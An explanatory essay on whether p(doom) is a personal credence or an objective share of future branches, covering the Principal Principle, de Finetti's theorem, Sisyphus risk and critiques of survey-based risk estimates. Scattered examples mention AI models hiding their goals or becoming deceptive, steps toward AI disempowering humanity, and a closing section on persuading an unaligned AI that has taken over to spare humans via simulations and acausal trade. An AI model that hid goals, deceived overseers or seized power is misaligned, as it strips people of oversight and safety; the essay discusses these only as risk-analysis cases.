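Someone who learned that AI catastrophe happens in exactly 15% of future branches by weight would presumably become 15% confident that it was coming. This match doesn't show that a catastrophe share is just a credence, because the match itself needs an explanation and doesn't always hold.

### The Principal Principle

The philosopher David Lewis explained the match in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) by asking readers how confident they would be in a series of cases. In the first, you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon and you know nothing else relevant, so you should be 50% confident of heads.

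Next, suppose that the coin's weight is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, but you remain certain that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis's answer is still 50%, because the earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of that. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You should now be nearly certain of heads, even though you still think the chance just before noon was 50%.

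Lewis's Principal Principle generalises these answers. If you know the chance of an event, and have no evidence that bypasses the chance, your credence in the event should equal the chance. If cr is a reasonable person's starting credence, A is the event and E is the rest of their evidence, then

cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

The evidence E must be "admissible", meaning it bears on the event only through the event's chance. Facts about the past are normally admissible, but the witness's report is not. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives another example of inadmissible evidence, a reliable crystal ball that shows the coin landing heads.

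The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* reports wide agreement that this principle, or something close to it, is a basic truth about chance. The main problem arises for theories on which chances just summarise everything that ever happens. On such a theory, if a coin now thought to be fair landed heads on its next million tosses, its chance of heads would not have been 50%. But a 50% chance allows for that run, so under the principle, someone certain that the chance is 50% should give some credence to a run that would mean it wasn't.

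Lewis and others amended the principle to deal with this, but the amendment makes almost no difference for most individual events. A catastrophe on one planet would probably have little effect on a summary of the whole universe, so the original principle is good enough for p(doom).

### From an unknown share to a credence

Nobody knows the catastrophe share, but the principle also applies to unknown chances. In Lewis's last case, you are 27% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be the weighted average:

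0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%.

Let C be the catastrophe share, and let p be someone's credence in catastrophe. By the principle, their credence in catastrophe, supposing that C equals x, should be x. Averaging over the values that they think C might have gives

p = Σ x · cr(C = x) = E[C],

where E[C] is the expected value of C.

titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, does this calculation for Harriet, the character who can't choose between three models of AI. She gives 5% credence to a model in which doom is almost certain, 70% to one in which its probability is 1%, and 25% to one in which it is negligible. Her p(doom) is therefore about 5.7%, which differs from the probability in each of her models.

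titotal is uneasy about such averages and imagines a cosmologist who has no idea how likely it is that our world is a simulation that somebody will switch off. He spreads his credence evenly over a hundred ranges, giving 1% to a risk between 10% and 100%, another 1% to a risk between 1% and 10%, and so on down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. His median estimate is 10⁻⁵⁰, but a journalist calculates the average and reports that he puts the risk at 1 in 230.

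About nine-tenths of that figure comes from the top range. The result sounds absurd because of the cosmologist's starting figures. A 1% credence that the risk is at least 10% already commits him to an overall risk of at least 1 in 1,000. If he finds that too high, he should lower the 1%.

So Harriet's credence p and the share C can be equal without being the same thing. If she learned that C was 15%, her credence would become 15%. If she then died, her credence would disappear but the share would remain. Credences and shares also follow the same mathematical rules, as *Study Sequence 6* points out, so calculations alone can't show which one a speaker means.

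### When the numbers come apart

A share can be out of date, as a share from before an election is once the result is known. In Lewis's example, someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:45 they are close and the chance is 78%. They should then be 78% confident, even though the chance at 11:00 was 42%.

The same applies to evidence about which branch you are in. Someone alive and free in 2051 could believe that the share in 2026 was 90% and still be certain that the catastrophe did not happen.

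If the reruns copy only a rough description, a person may know something that the description leaves out. Suppose the description covers public knowledge and gives a share of 15%, but an engineer has discovered that her company's newest model is hiding its goals. Lewis would normally count her discovery as admissible, because it is a fact about the past. But she would be foolish to stay at 15%, because she needs the share among reruns that include what she discovered.

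Someone can generally use a rough share as a guide only if the description includes all their relevant evidence. But a share fitted to one person's knowledge is close to being that person's credence. The two differ only because the share depends on a measure over exact starting states, and if that measure just expresses the person's own opinion, they don't differ at all.

Branch weights avoid this problem, since they don't depend on what anybody knows. But as Kent pointed out, a person can accept that the weights exist without letting them guide belief. *From Chance to Credence* explains that anyone who identifies chance with some feature of the world has to show why knowing about that feature should constrain our expectations. The arguments from bets and from self-locating uncertainty are meant to show this for branch weights. Someone unconvinced by them could know that catastrophe has 10%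 of the weight and still not be 10% confident of it.

### What a real share would add

A claim about the share can be false even when the matching credence is reasonable, as with the die whose faces were partly hidden. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (Kim, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a coin with the same face on both sides. If you don't know which face it is, you can reasonably be 50% confident of heads, but the share of heads in a series of tosses would be either 0% or 100%.

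Likewise, someone can have a p(doom) of 15% while being sure that the catastrophe share is not 15%. If they say that the share *is* 15% and it is really 60%, they are mistaken about the world. A credence of 15% can't be false in that way, though it can be a poor response to the evidence or conflict with the person's other credences. After a catastrophe, people might also say that 60% was more accurate, but they would be comparing the credence with what happened, which doesn't require a share.

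If there is a share, two people who say 5% and 90% may be disagreeing about a single quantity. They may also agree on more than their figures suggest. Suppose they both think the share is either 2% or 95%. One is 97% sure that it is 2%, which gives a p(doom) of about 5%. The other is 95% sure that it is 95%, which gives about 90%. They disagree about which value is correct, but both think the share is neither 5% nor 90%.

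Two people with the same p(doom) can also have very different views of the world. Anna is certain that the share is 15%. Ben thinks there is a 15% probability that catastrophe is inevitable and an 85% probability that it is impossible. They would accept the same bets on catastrophe because each has a p(doom) of 15%.

Even without a share, people disagree about facts, such as whether a catastrophe will happen and how hard it is to control AI. A share would also make it possible in principle to settle their disagreement about the probability, though nobody could ever collect the information needed to do so. Lewis derives from the Principal Principle that two reasonable people who knew the complete history of the world so far, and exactly how chances depend on history, would have to agree on the credence. Without such chances, two reasonable people could examine all the same facts and one might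 still say 5% and the other 90%.

Stability is a weaker reason to distinguish the two. Suppose a new test result is twice as likely if catastrophe is inevitable as if it is impossible. Ben's odds go from 15:85 to 30:85, so his p(doom) rises to about 26%. Anna's doesn't change, because the result could affect it only by changing her mind about the share, and she is already certain of the share. Lewis calls a credence like Anna's "resilient".

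Anna's credence is stable because she is certain, and the existence of a share would not justify anyone in being that certain. Even her credence should change as events unfold, as it does in the labyrinth. So the fact that people revise their p(doom) after every major AI release is not evidence against a share. They may be learning about a fixed share, or the share may have changed since their last estimate.

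The clearest difference between a credence and a share of future branches is that a credence can cover facts that are settled but unknown. On Lewis's account, the past is no longer a matter of chance. If a company finished training a model last month, the chance that the model has hidden goals is already 0 or 1, but an outsider might reasonably have a credence of 30%. Branches that split from today can't give the 30%, because they all inherit the same model. In rough reruns, the share with hidden goals would depend on the measure, as it does for any hidden fact.

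Mathematics doesn't vary even in rough reruns. If a safety method relies on a conjecture, the conjecture is true in every rerun or in none. Lewis's own theory handles this case poorly, because it spreads credence over possible worlds and a mathematical truth holds in all of them. An ideally reasonable person would then be certain of every theorem. Real people can be 60% confident in a conjecture, and explaining that requires a less demanding account of credence. Since their p(doom) includes this kind of uncertainty, it can't simply be a share of reruns or branches, though it may be an estimate of one.

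### Whether rerun talk only makes a credence vivid

On the deflationary view, "15 out of 100 reruns" means only "I'm 15% confident". Many people find "30 times out of 100" easier to picture than "30%", and this wording can help speakers check whether they believe the number they give. Someone who casually puts the risk at 1% might hesitate to say that 99 out of 100 reruns turn out fine.

This view fits how people usually talk. Hardly anyone who mentions reruns says what the reruns hold fixed, and people who revise their figure after reading an argument don't think the argument changed the reruns.

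The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and treated all objective chance this way. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, traces the idea to David Hume, who held that chance is a projection of our beliefs. De Finetti then showed how reasoning about chances could arise from a symmetry in those beliefs.

If the order of results from a coin of unknown bias makes no difference to your credences, you are equally confident in heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that if your credences about an endless series of tosses have this symmetry, they are the same as those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and averages over its possible values.

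For example, someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely has a credence of 1/4 in three heads in a row and 1/5 in four. After seeing three heads, they should be (1/5) ÷ (1/4), or 80%, confident of a fourth. Someone who never thinks about bias could start with the same two credences and reach the same 80%.

This theorem applies well to imagined reruns, because they have no natural order. If someone's credences about an endless series of reruns don't depend on how the reruns are numbered, their credence p that any given rerun ends in catastrophe will equal E[C], their expectation of the long-run share of catastrophes, C. This holds whether or not the world contains such a share. Someone who believes in C can use p = E[C] to form a credence, but the formula is not evidence that C exists.

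Schwarz reports that de Finetti's view is popular in parts of statistics and philosophy but that most people have not accepted it. It is hard to believe that the half-life of uranium is a projection of anyone's beliefs, since uranium was decaying long before anyone had beliefs. The symmetry is also compatible with objective chance. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) combine the symmetry with a mathematical theory of random sequences to derive Lewis's principle without circular reasoning.

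But a person can believe in objective chances for uranium and still use "15 out of 100 reruns" as a figure of speech, as most people who say it probably do. A speaker who explicitly defines p(doom) as a branch weight should be taken literally, because they have made a claim about physics that could be false.

### An unknowable but correct value

*Objective vs. Subjective Probability* holds that the branch measure is real but inaccessible. If so, p(doom) has a correct value even if no one can find it.

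Lewis gives a good account of what "correct" could mean here. He describes chance as "objectified" credence, the credence a reasonable person would have if they knew the whole of history up to now and how chances depend on it. A correct p(doom) in this sense is the figure you would give if you knew everything about the present.

However, people who don't know the true share make no mistake by giving a different figure. Lewis warns that his principle does not tell you to be 50% confident of heads whenever a coin is fair, regardless of what you believe about it. With Kim's coin, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. Someone who announced 100% with no evidence would have a fifty-fifty chance of naming the true value, but would be unreasonable either way. A p(doom) is an estimate of the share, and whether it is reasonable depends on the evidence behind it.

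It may also be impossible to estimate the share reliably. Kim proves, under some basic assumptions, that a machine can learn a true probability only if it can observe that probability directly, which roughly means calculating it from the frequency in a true population. A machine here is any device that follows explicit instructions, with no limit on time or expense. Kim's standard for learning is strict, since the machine must be right nearly all the time and be assured that it is. Rough estimates can fall short of this standard and still be useful, but p(doom) forecasters have no archive to check theirs against, as weather forecasters do.

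### Whether p(doom) has a canonical probability

Perhaps the evidence could not lead even ideal reasoners to the same figure. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues this in a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if it stays roughly the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers' routine observations would force anyone who started with a different figure to revise it.

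The author thinks that evidence about AI can't do this, because frameworks that predict doom and frameworks that predict safety fit the record so far equally well. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 90% in one group of models and 2% in another. Framework 1 favours the high-risk group by 9 to 1, and Framework 2 favours the low-risk group by the same odds.

| New evidence | p(doom) in Framework 1 | p(doom) in Framework 2 |
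|---|---|---|
| None yet | 81% | 11% |
| Equally likely in both groups of models | 81% | 11% |
| 100 times as likely in the low-risk group | 9% | 2% |

Evidence like that in the last row would bring the frameworks much closer together, but the author argues that we are getting only the kind in the row above it.

In the essay, a framework's starting odds for a theory depend on how simply the framework can describe it. The author compares a framework to a programming language in which each extra binary digit in a program halves its starting probability. A theory that is ten digits shorter in one language than in another therefore starts out 1,024 times as probable in the first. The length of the program needed to translate between two frameworks limits how far they can disagree, so the author denies that people may pick any p(doom) they like.

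Some evidence may even move people's estimates further apart. The author imagines an AI model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who thinks like the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky might conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and raise their p(doom). Someone who follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in comparing advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition might see the discovery as a warning that will prompt governments to act, and lower theirs. The author offers these reactions as illustrations and doesn't claim to speak for either man.

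This explains why arguments about p(doom) go on for so long, but it does not show that they must. The explanation rests on the assumption that rival frameworks fit the evidence equally well, and some of the evidence may favor one over another. Researchers can test claims about how training shapes a model's goals, or how governments respond to accidents, long before any catastrophe. The security-flaw example also fits poorly with the assumption, since a discovery that changes both sides' estimates is not neutral evidence. As a remedy, the author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates.

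An exact branch weight would answer part of the author's argument that a precise p(doom) measures only "the algorithmic cost of your own worldview". If many-worlds is true and the catastrophe has a clear definition and deadline, it also has a branch weight, a physical quantity that is the same for everyone. If an oracle told users of both frameworks that this weight was 30%, and they all accepted the Principal Principle for branch weights, they would all move to 30%.

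But without an oracle, the weight is not part of the available evidence. Each framework would have its own beliefs about C, so E[C] would still be 81% in one and 11% in the other. So the weight's existence doesn't make p(doom) canonical in the author's sense.

The other argument concerns the definition of catastrophe. No finite period of observation can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", just as none can confirm a permanent loss of control. A program that must classify each future after examining a finite part of it will therefore get some futures wrong. Making the program more accurate would require information that neither calculation nor data can supply.

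A set of futures can still have a definite total branch weight even if no program can classify every future correctly. If you toss a fair coin forever, the probability that heads eventually stops appearing is exactly zero, even though no finite number of tosses can confirm that heads will never appear again. The difficulty of classifying futures doesn't arise for extinction by 2050, because a program would need to examine each future only up to the end of that year.

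## How much of the risk would be the same in every rerun?

A person can reasonably be 50% confident of heads for both a fair coin and Kim's coin, which has the same unknown face on both sides. After landing heads once, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, but Kim's coin will land heads every time.

*Varying uncertainty* is about events that turn out differently across reruns or branches, such as how the fair coin lands. *Shared uncertainty* is about facts that are the same in all of them, such as which face Kim's coin has. A person's p(doom) usually contains both. For example, they may not know whether a certain training method makes AI models deceptive, which is the same in every rerun, or whether a government would notice the deception in time, which could vary.

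### Worlds that are not branches

People on LessWrong often talk about "the worlds where the alignment problem is relatively easy", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In the forum thread *What to read on the informal multi world model*, a reader asked where this usage came from. One participant answered that the "worlds" are the possibilities that fit what the speaker knows, and that they have almost nothing to do with quantum mechanics. You can picture each world as a computer program that might have generated everything we observe, with a probability that you revise as evidence comes in. Another participant traced the vocabulary to modal logic, the study of possibility and necessity, where it was in use before Everett proposed many-worlds.

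On this reading, the mathematics of training is the same in all our future branches, so alignment is equally difficult in all of them.

A third participant wanted people to stop talking this way because it leads them to assume that humanity must survive in some branches. Suppose a computer takes ten minutes to do a calculation whose correct answer is 63. The computer and its user split into an enormous number of branches during those ten minutes, but practically all of them end with 63 on the screen, or with 62 if a programming mistake makes the program give that answer. AI development could be similar, with a process already under way that will kill everyone, or save everyone, in nearly every branch.

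The person who replied argued that "every single branch" is an extremely demanding condition. Suppose that stray radiation flips a given bit of memory with a probability of 10⁻¹², and that 200 particular bits must flip to produce a wrong answer. The probability of a wrong answer is then 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. If the world's computers perform 10²² operations a second, we should expect to wait about 10²³⁷⁰ years for one such error, but it still happens in some branches. The Earth is far less predictable than a computer with error correction, so they were confident that humanity survives in at least some branches.

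The same person also wrote that "model uncertainty dominates quantum uncertainty", meaning that most of our doubt about the outcome comes from not understanding AI well enough, and little from events that quantum physics leaves open. So the two sides could agree that the catastrophe share is probably close to 0% or 100%.

Another comment in the thread claimed that if there is a 99% chance of annihilation, 1% of worlds are guaranteed to have survivors. This is true if 99% is the share of branches, by weight, in which annihilation happens. It is false if 99% is someone's credence, because they may think annihilation happens either in essentially every branch or in essentially none.

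Confusing branches with possible worlds can also distort comparisons. Participants in another online discussion considered whether Everett branches with 4% or 1% economic growth had a better chance of getting safe AI before dangerous AI. Among possible worlds, faster growth might be a sign that powerful AI is easier to build than we thought. But the mathematics of building AI is the same in every branch that splits from today, so the branches' growth rates would differ because of events such as wars, elections and bad harvests. The answer for branches could therefore be the opposite of the answer for possible worlds.

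### Dividing the uncertainty

We can measure the two kinds of uncertainty by scoring catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. For someone with a credence of p in catastrophe, the expected score is p. The variance, which is the expected squared distance of the score from p, is p(1 − p). It is largest when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain either way.

Let C be the catastrophe share, whose value the person doesn't know, so that p = E[C] as before. The variance then divides into two parts:

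p(1 − p) = E[C(1 − C)] + Var(C).

The first part measures varying uncertainty. If the person learned the value of C, a variance of C(1 − C) would remain, and E averages this over the possible values of C. The second part, the variance of C, measures shared uncertainty. The equation holds because the first part equals p − E[C²] and the second equals E[C²] − p², which add up to p − p².

Suppose Anna and Ben each now have a p(doom) of 30%. Anna is certain that the share is 30%. Ben is 30% confident that catastrophe is inevitable and 70% confident that it is impossible. A third person, Cleo, thinks the share could be anything from 0 to 1, and her beliefs follow a Beta(0.6, 1.4) distribution. She is about 31% confident that the share is below 10% and about 24% confident that it is above 50%. Her average is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.4), or 30%, so she has the same p(doom).

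| Person | Varying uncertainty | Shared uncertainty | Risk in a second run after surviving the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.21 | 0 | 30% |
| Ben | 0 | 0.21 | 0% |
| Cleo | 0.14 | 0.07 | 20% |

The last column gives the risk in a second run if humanity survives the first and history then starts again from the same description. Both runs have the same share C but are otherwise independent. The probability of surviving the first run and then having a catastrophe in the second is E[(1 − C)C], which equals the varying part of the variance. Dividing this by 1 − p, the probability of surviving the first run, gives the risk in the second. For Cleo this is 0.14/0.7, or 20%.

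If humanity survives one run, Anna learns nothing about the share, because she was already certain of it. Ben learns that catastrophe was impossible all along. Cleo now thinks low shares are more likely than she did before. This all assumes that survival is ordinary evidence, which some people dispute because there would be no observers if humanity had not survived.

How the uncertainty divides between the two kinds also depends on what the reruns hold fixed. If the reruns are exact and the laws are deterministic, every rerun ends the same way, so anyone with a p(doom) of 30% is in Ben's position. If the reruns match only a rough description of the world, some of that uncertainty is about things that vary from one rerun to the next.

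### Developing AI twice

Civilisation might have to develop advanced AI more than once. An online essay from December 2025 describes a scenario in which humanity builds superintelligent AI safely, but a pandemic, a nuclear war or a failed AI takeover later sets technology back by at least a century. People would then have to develop AI again, perhaps without the knowledge that made the first attempt safe. The essay calls this additional danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder uphill.

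Let p be the risk of existential catastrophe in the first run, and let q be the probability of such a setback if humanity survives that run. If the second run is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

p + (1 − p)qp.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the total existential risk this century, from AI and everything else, at about one in six, or 17%. If q is 10%, the second run adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, bringing the total to about 18.4%.

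For some dangers, the indirect risk could be larger than the direct one. Ord puts the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war forces civilisation to start again, and the second run has a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, the indirect risk is 0.5%.

A commenter objected that the formula treats all risk like the toss of a fair coin. If alignment is instead like a coin with two identical faces, solving it once shows that civilisation will solve it again, so a second run adds no risk. For example, someone might think that brute force and enough data either will or won't solve alignment, but not know which. Another commenter called this a key point, but added that many risks are mixtures, where we spread our credence over several possible probabilities.

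The formula is easy to adapt to mixtures. If C is the share in both runs, the total risk is

p + q × E[C(1 − C)].

The second run therefore adds q times the varying part of the uncertainty. With p at 30% and q at 10%, the total is 32.1% for Anna, 30.0% for Ben and 31.4% for Cleo.

The gap widens if civilisation can collapse again and again. With the same p and q in every run, the essay gives the eventual risk as

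p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

If q is 50%, this comes to about 46% for Anna. Ben's figure stays at 30%, because in his view every run ends the same way. For Cleo, we apply the formula to each possible value of C and average the results, which gives about 40%.

One respondent accepted that the risk from AI misalignment should be lower in a second run than in the first, but added that engineered pandemics seem more like a matter of chance, so surviving one dangerous period would be less reassuring about the next. This seems right, since a pandemic may depend on what one person does with one sample.

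But even Ben shouldn't be sure that a second attempt at AI would be safe. Civilisation after a collapse would start from different conditions than today's, and some facts that are the same in every branch from today could be different by then.

| What someone may be unsure about | The same in every branch from today? | The same after a collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular training method makes models deceptive | Yes | Yes |
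| Whether a model that already exists has hidden goals | Yes | Not relevant, because developers would train new models |
| Whether companies stand to gain from building AI | Mostly | Probably |
| Who is in government when AI becomes dangerous | No | No |

The essay's author suspects that today's society is handling AI unusually well, so a later one would probably do worse. If the risk is 5% in the first run and 20% in the second, a 10% chance of a setback adds about two percentage points, or 40% of the original risk.

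After a collapse, people might also have forgotten how to align AI, because disk drives fail after years without maintenance and the collapse could kill most of the few people with practical experience of alignment. Commenters replied that digital files are easy to copy, and that some alignment techniques closely resemble the techniques that make AI capable. A civilisation that could build advanced AI again might therefore rediscover how to align it.

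Having solved alignment once shows that it can be solved, but not that the next civilisation will solve it in time. Ben's second-run risk is zero only if the facts that stay the same guarantee success, whoever is in charge.

### Averaging over worlds with different risks

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow tried to calculate how likely we are to live in a world with a low or a high risk of catastrophe. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is invented. Froolow used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe happens only if several steps all happen.

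Forty-two people answered an online survey about the steps. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the first is conditional on someone having invented AI with general abilities.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build such systems and use them | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
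| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI encounters situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. Froolow then used a method from a 2018 paper on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk of catastrophe was below 3% in about half of the simulated worlds and at least 50% in about 5% of them.

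Low risks are common because a single low answer is enough to make the risk low. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the risk stays there even if the last answer is 100%. Froolow summarised the 5,000 results with a kind of geometric mean, which gave a headline risk of 1.6%.

If the risk in each simulated world is a possible value of C, the credence in catastrophe should be the arithmetic mean of those risks, not the geometric mean. Suppose you think C is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. In 200 such cases, 100 with each value, you would expect about one catastrophe in the first hundred and 50 in the second. That is 51 in 200, or 25.5%, which is the arithmetic mean, E[C]. The geometric mean is the square root of 1% × 50%, or about 7.1%.

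A critic of the essay gave an example in which the geometric mean produces credences that are incoherent as well as too low. A fair coin decides whether you will next toss a coin with a 99% chance of heads or one with a 1% chance. Your credence in heads on the second toss should be 50%, but the geometric mean of the two chances is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two credences add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

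Froolow replied that the essay takes the geometric mean of the odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4, and then converts the result back to a probability. That fixes the coin example, since odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 average to even odds, but the general problem remains. For equal confidence in 1% and 50%, this method gives about 9.1%, still far below the arithmetic mean of 25.5%.

The odds method can lead a bettor to turn down a good bet. In another of the critic's examples, you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. If you use the arithmetic mean, 25%, pressing it is worth $5 on average. The odds method gives 9%, which makes pressing it seem to lose about $11 on average, so you wouldn't press it.

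Froolow and others defended the geometric mean by pointing out that it can work well for combining forecasts from different people. If three forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, there may be good reasons to settle on about 1%, the geometric mean, rather than 3.7%, the arithmetic mean. But that is a way to decide what to believe when people disagree. Once you have decided how confident you are in each possible value of C, your credence in catastrophe has to be the arithmetic mean of those values, weighted by your confidence in each.

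Froolow also thought that the choice of average was a distraction, because no single number can replace the whole distribution. For example, the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but trousers made to fit that average would fit nobody. But someone who asks for a p(doom) wants one number, and the shape of the distribution doesn't change how to calculate it. The shape might still matter to a grant-maker, who might want to know whether a 10% risk is 10% in every plausible world or close to 100% in a few of them.

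Picking answers at random doesn't lower the arithmetic mean either. If the six picks are independent, the average of their products should equal the product of the six averages, or 18.7%, apart from sampling error. The reported arithmetic means are lower, "perhaps around 15%" in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and about 9.7% in comments on a forum version of the essay, so the calculation may differ in some detail from its description. All three figures are still several times the headline figure of 1.6%.

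The geometric mean also depends on how we divide a risk into steps. Suppose you choose an urn at random and draw a ball from it, with an overall 10% chance that the ball is dangerous. The same critic described three ways that 10% could arise.

| Risk in the urn you choose | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Variance due to the choice of urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 10.0% | Almost none |
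| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 4.6% | 9% |
| 0.1% nine times in ten, otherwise 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% | 98% |

In all three cases, the chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%. If the urn stands for facts that are the same in every rerun and the draw stands for events that vary, the last column gives the fraction of the uncertainty that is shared across reruns. This fraction doesn't affect the overall risk.

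The survey also doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty about AI is shared. The simulated worlds differ because people gave different answers, not because any one person was uncertain about C. Suppose all 42 people had answered 60% to every question because they were each 60% confident of each of six separate facts that were already settled. Every simulated world would have the same risk, 0.6⁶ or about 4.7%, as if everyone were certain of the share, like Anna. But they would all think that C was either 0 or 1, like Ben.

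The simulation also leaves out correlations between the steps' probabilities. Suppose catastrophe needs only two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. If the two probabilities are independent, the overall risk is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, averaging 25%. If one fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes both probabilities high or both low, the overall risk is either 1% or 81%, averaging 41%. Shared causes can therefore raise p(doom) itself, as well as the shared part of the uncertainty. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

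In *What are the odds*, Grossi (2025) makes a related argument about models in which harm has to get through several layers of protection. Grossi argues that if we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, the structural relationships between the layers make doom more probable than we might first think.

Jenner made a different objection to the essay, that a model in which many things must all go wrong gives very biased results compared with a broader range of models. If an AI could disempower humanity in either of two ways, for example, a low probability for one wouldn't rule out the other. Froolow merged some of the steps to leave four, and the geometric mean hardly changed. But the shorter model still required every step to happen, so this test doesn't answer Jenner's objection.

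A survey could measure the two kinds of uncertainty more directly by adding one question. After asking people for their p(doom), it could ask what they think the risk would be in a second run from the same starting point if humanity survived the first. The second answer divided by the first is the fraction of their uncertainty that varies between reruns. For Cleo, that fraction is two-thirds. Someone who answered 15% and then 5% would be treating a third of their uncertainty as varying and two-thirds as shared.

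## When would the share change what people should do?

Anna, Ben and Cleo each have a p(doom) of 30%, but they disagree about C, the catastrophe share. Anna is certain that it is 30%, Ben thinks it is either 0% or 100%, and Cleo thinks it could be anything in between. This disagreement makes no difference to most decisions.

### Why p(doom) is usually enough

Suppose Anna and Ben are each considering spending their pension savings now. If AI causes a catastrophe before they retire, they will be better off for having spent the money, by an amount they value at £8,000. If it doesn't, they will be £2,000 worse off. Anna expects the gain in 30% of branches and the loss in 70%, an average gain of £1,000. Ben thinks the outcome is the same in every branch, but he is 30% confident that it is the gain and 70% confident that it is the loss, so his expected gain is also £1,000.

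In general, if an act is worth *a* in a catastrophe and *b* otherwise, its expected value for a given share is Ca + (1 − C)b. Averaging over the possible values of C gives

E[Ca + (1 − C)b] = pa + (1 − p)b,

so only p matters. If the act itself changes the risk, the calculation uses the p that goes with that act.

Believing in many-worlds doesn't change what people should do if Deutsch and Wallace are right that branch weights should guide decisions as probabilities do. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* interprets the weights as how much people should care about each of their futures. Someone who doesn't know the weights can average over their possible values, which again gives p = E[C].

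On the Effective Altruism Forum, dotsam asked whether believers in many-worlds should avoid long shots and choose projects that do some good in as many worlds as possible (*dotsam's shortform*). Someone replied that the fraction of worlds works like a probability, so little needs to change. A project that saves 1,000 people in 1% of branches by weight is still better than one that saves five people in all of them. *Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* likewise argues that many-worlds should affect how we feel about events but not how we make decisions.

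Khawaja's point about pain on low-weight branches is an objection to this. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) contrasts branching with an ordinary gamble, where an outcome that doesn't happen hurts nobody. Someone persuaded by this might refuse to trade a small weight of misery for a large weight of happiness. They would then have to reconsider every risky choice, not only those about AI, including whether to drive to work.

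The share does matter to someone who can investigate before deciding. If Ben could find out which kind of world he lives in, he would spend his savings only if catastrophe were inevitable. His expected gain would rise to 30% of £8,000, or £2,400, so the information is worth £1,400 to him. Anna would pay nothing to learn C, because she is already certain of it. The share also matters if civilisation has to develop AI again after a collapse.

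The share could also matter in more unusual cases, such as if people in surviving branches can help people in doomed ones, or if someone cares how survival is spread across branches.

### Payment from surviving branches

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposed a way for survivors to help. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it would run many realistic simulations of civilisations about to build advanced AI. Whenever a simulated AI took over but let the humans live freely on Earth, the survivors would give the AI ten real planets.

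An AI that had really taken over would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. It would lose one planet by sparing humanity if its world was real, and gain ten if its world was simulated. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare humanity if it thinks the probability of being in such a simulation is more than 1/11.

Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. An AI that cares about every branch in proportion to its weight might give up something in its own branch in exchange for more in another. Let s be the weight of the surviving branches, and 1 − s the weight of the doomed ones. If the AI gives up a fraction f of its universe and the survivors give it a fraction g of theirs, it comes out ahead only if

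s × g > (1 − s) × f.

Survivors can't offer more than everything they have, so g is at most 1. If s is tiny, they can get at most a fraction of about s of each doomed universe in return.

This was the basis of an objection from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes his earlier remark that a 20% chance of success is not the same as success in 20% of Everett branches. He guessed that the outcome was "grossly overdetermined", meaning that nearly all branches from the present end the same way. If success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving branches would have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, and their inhabitants would struggle to buy even a single star for the people in the other branches.

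Soares explained in the comments that 2⁻⁷⁵, about one in 38 billion trillion, was the threshold at which survivors would have to trade their entire universe for one star. That implies a universe with roughly 38 billion trillion stars. Many readers had taken the figure as his estimate of the weight of survivors.

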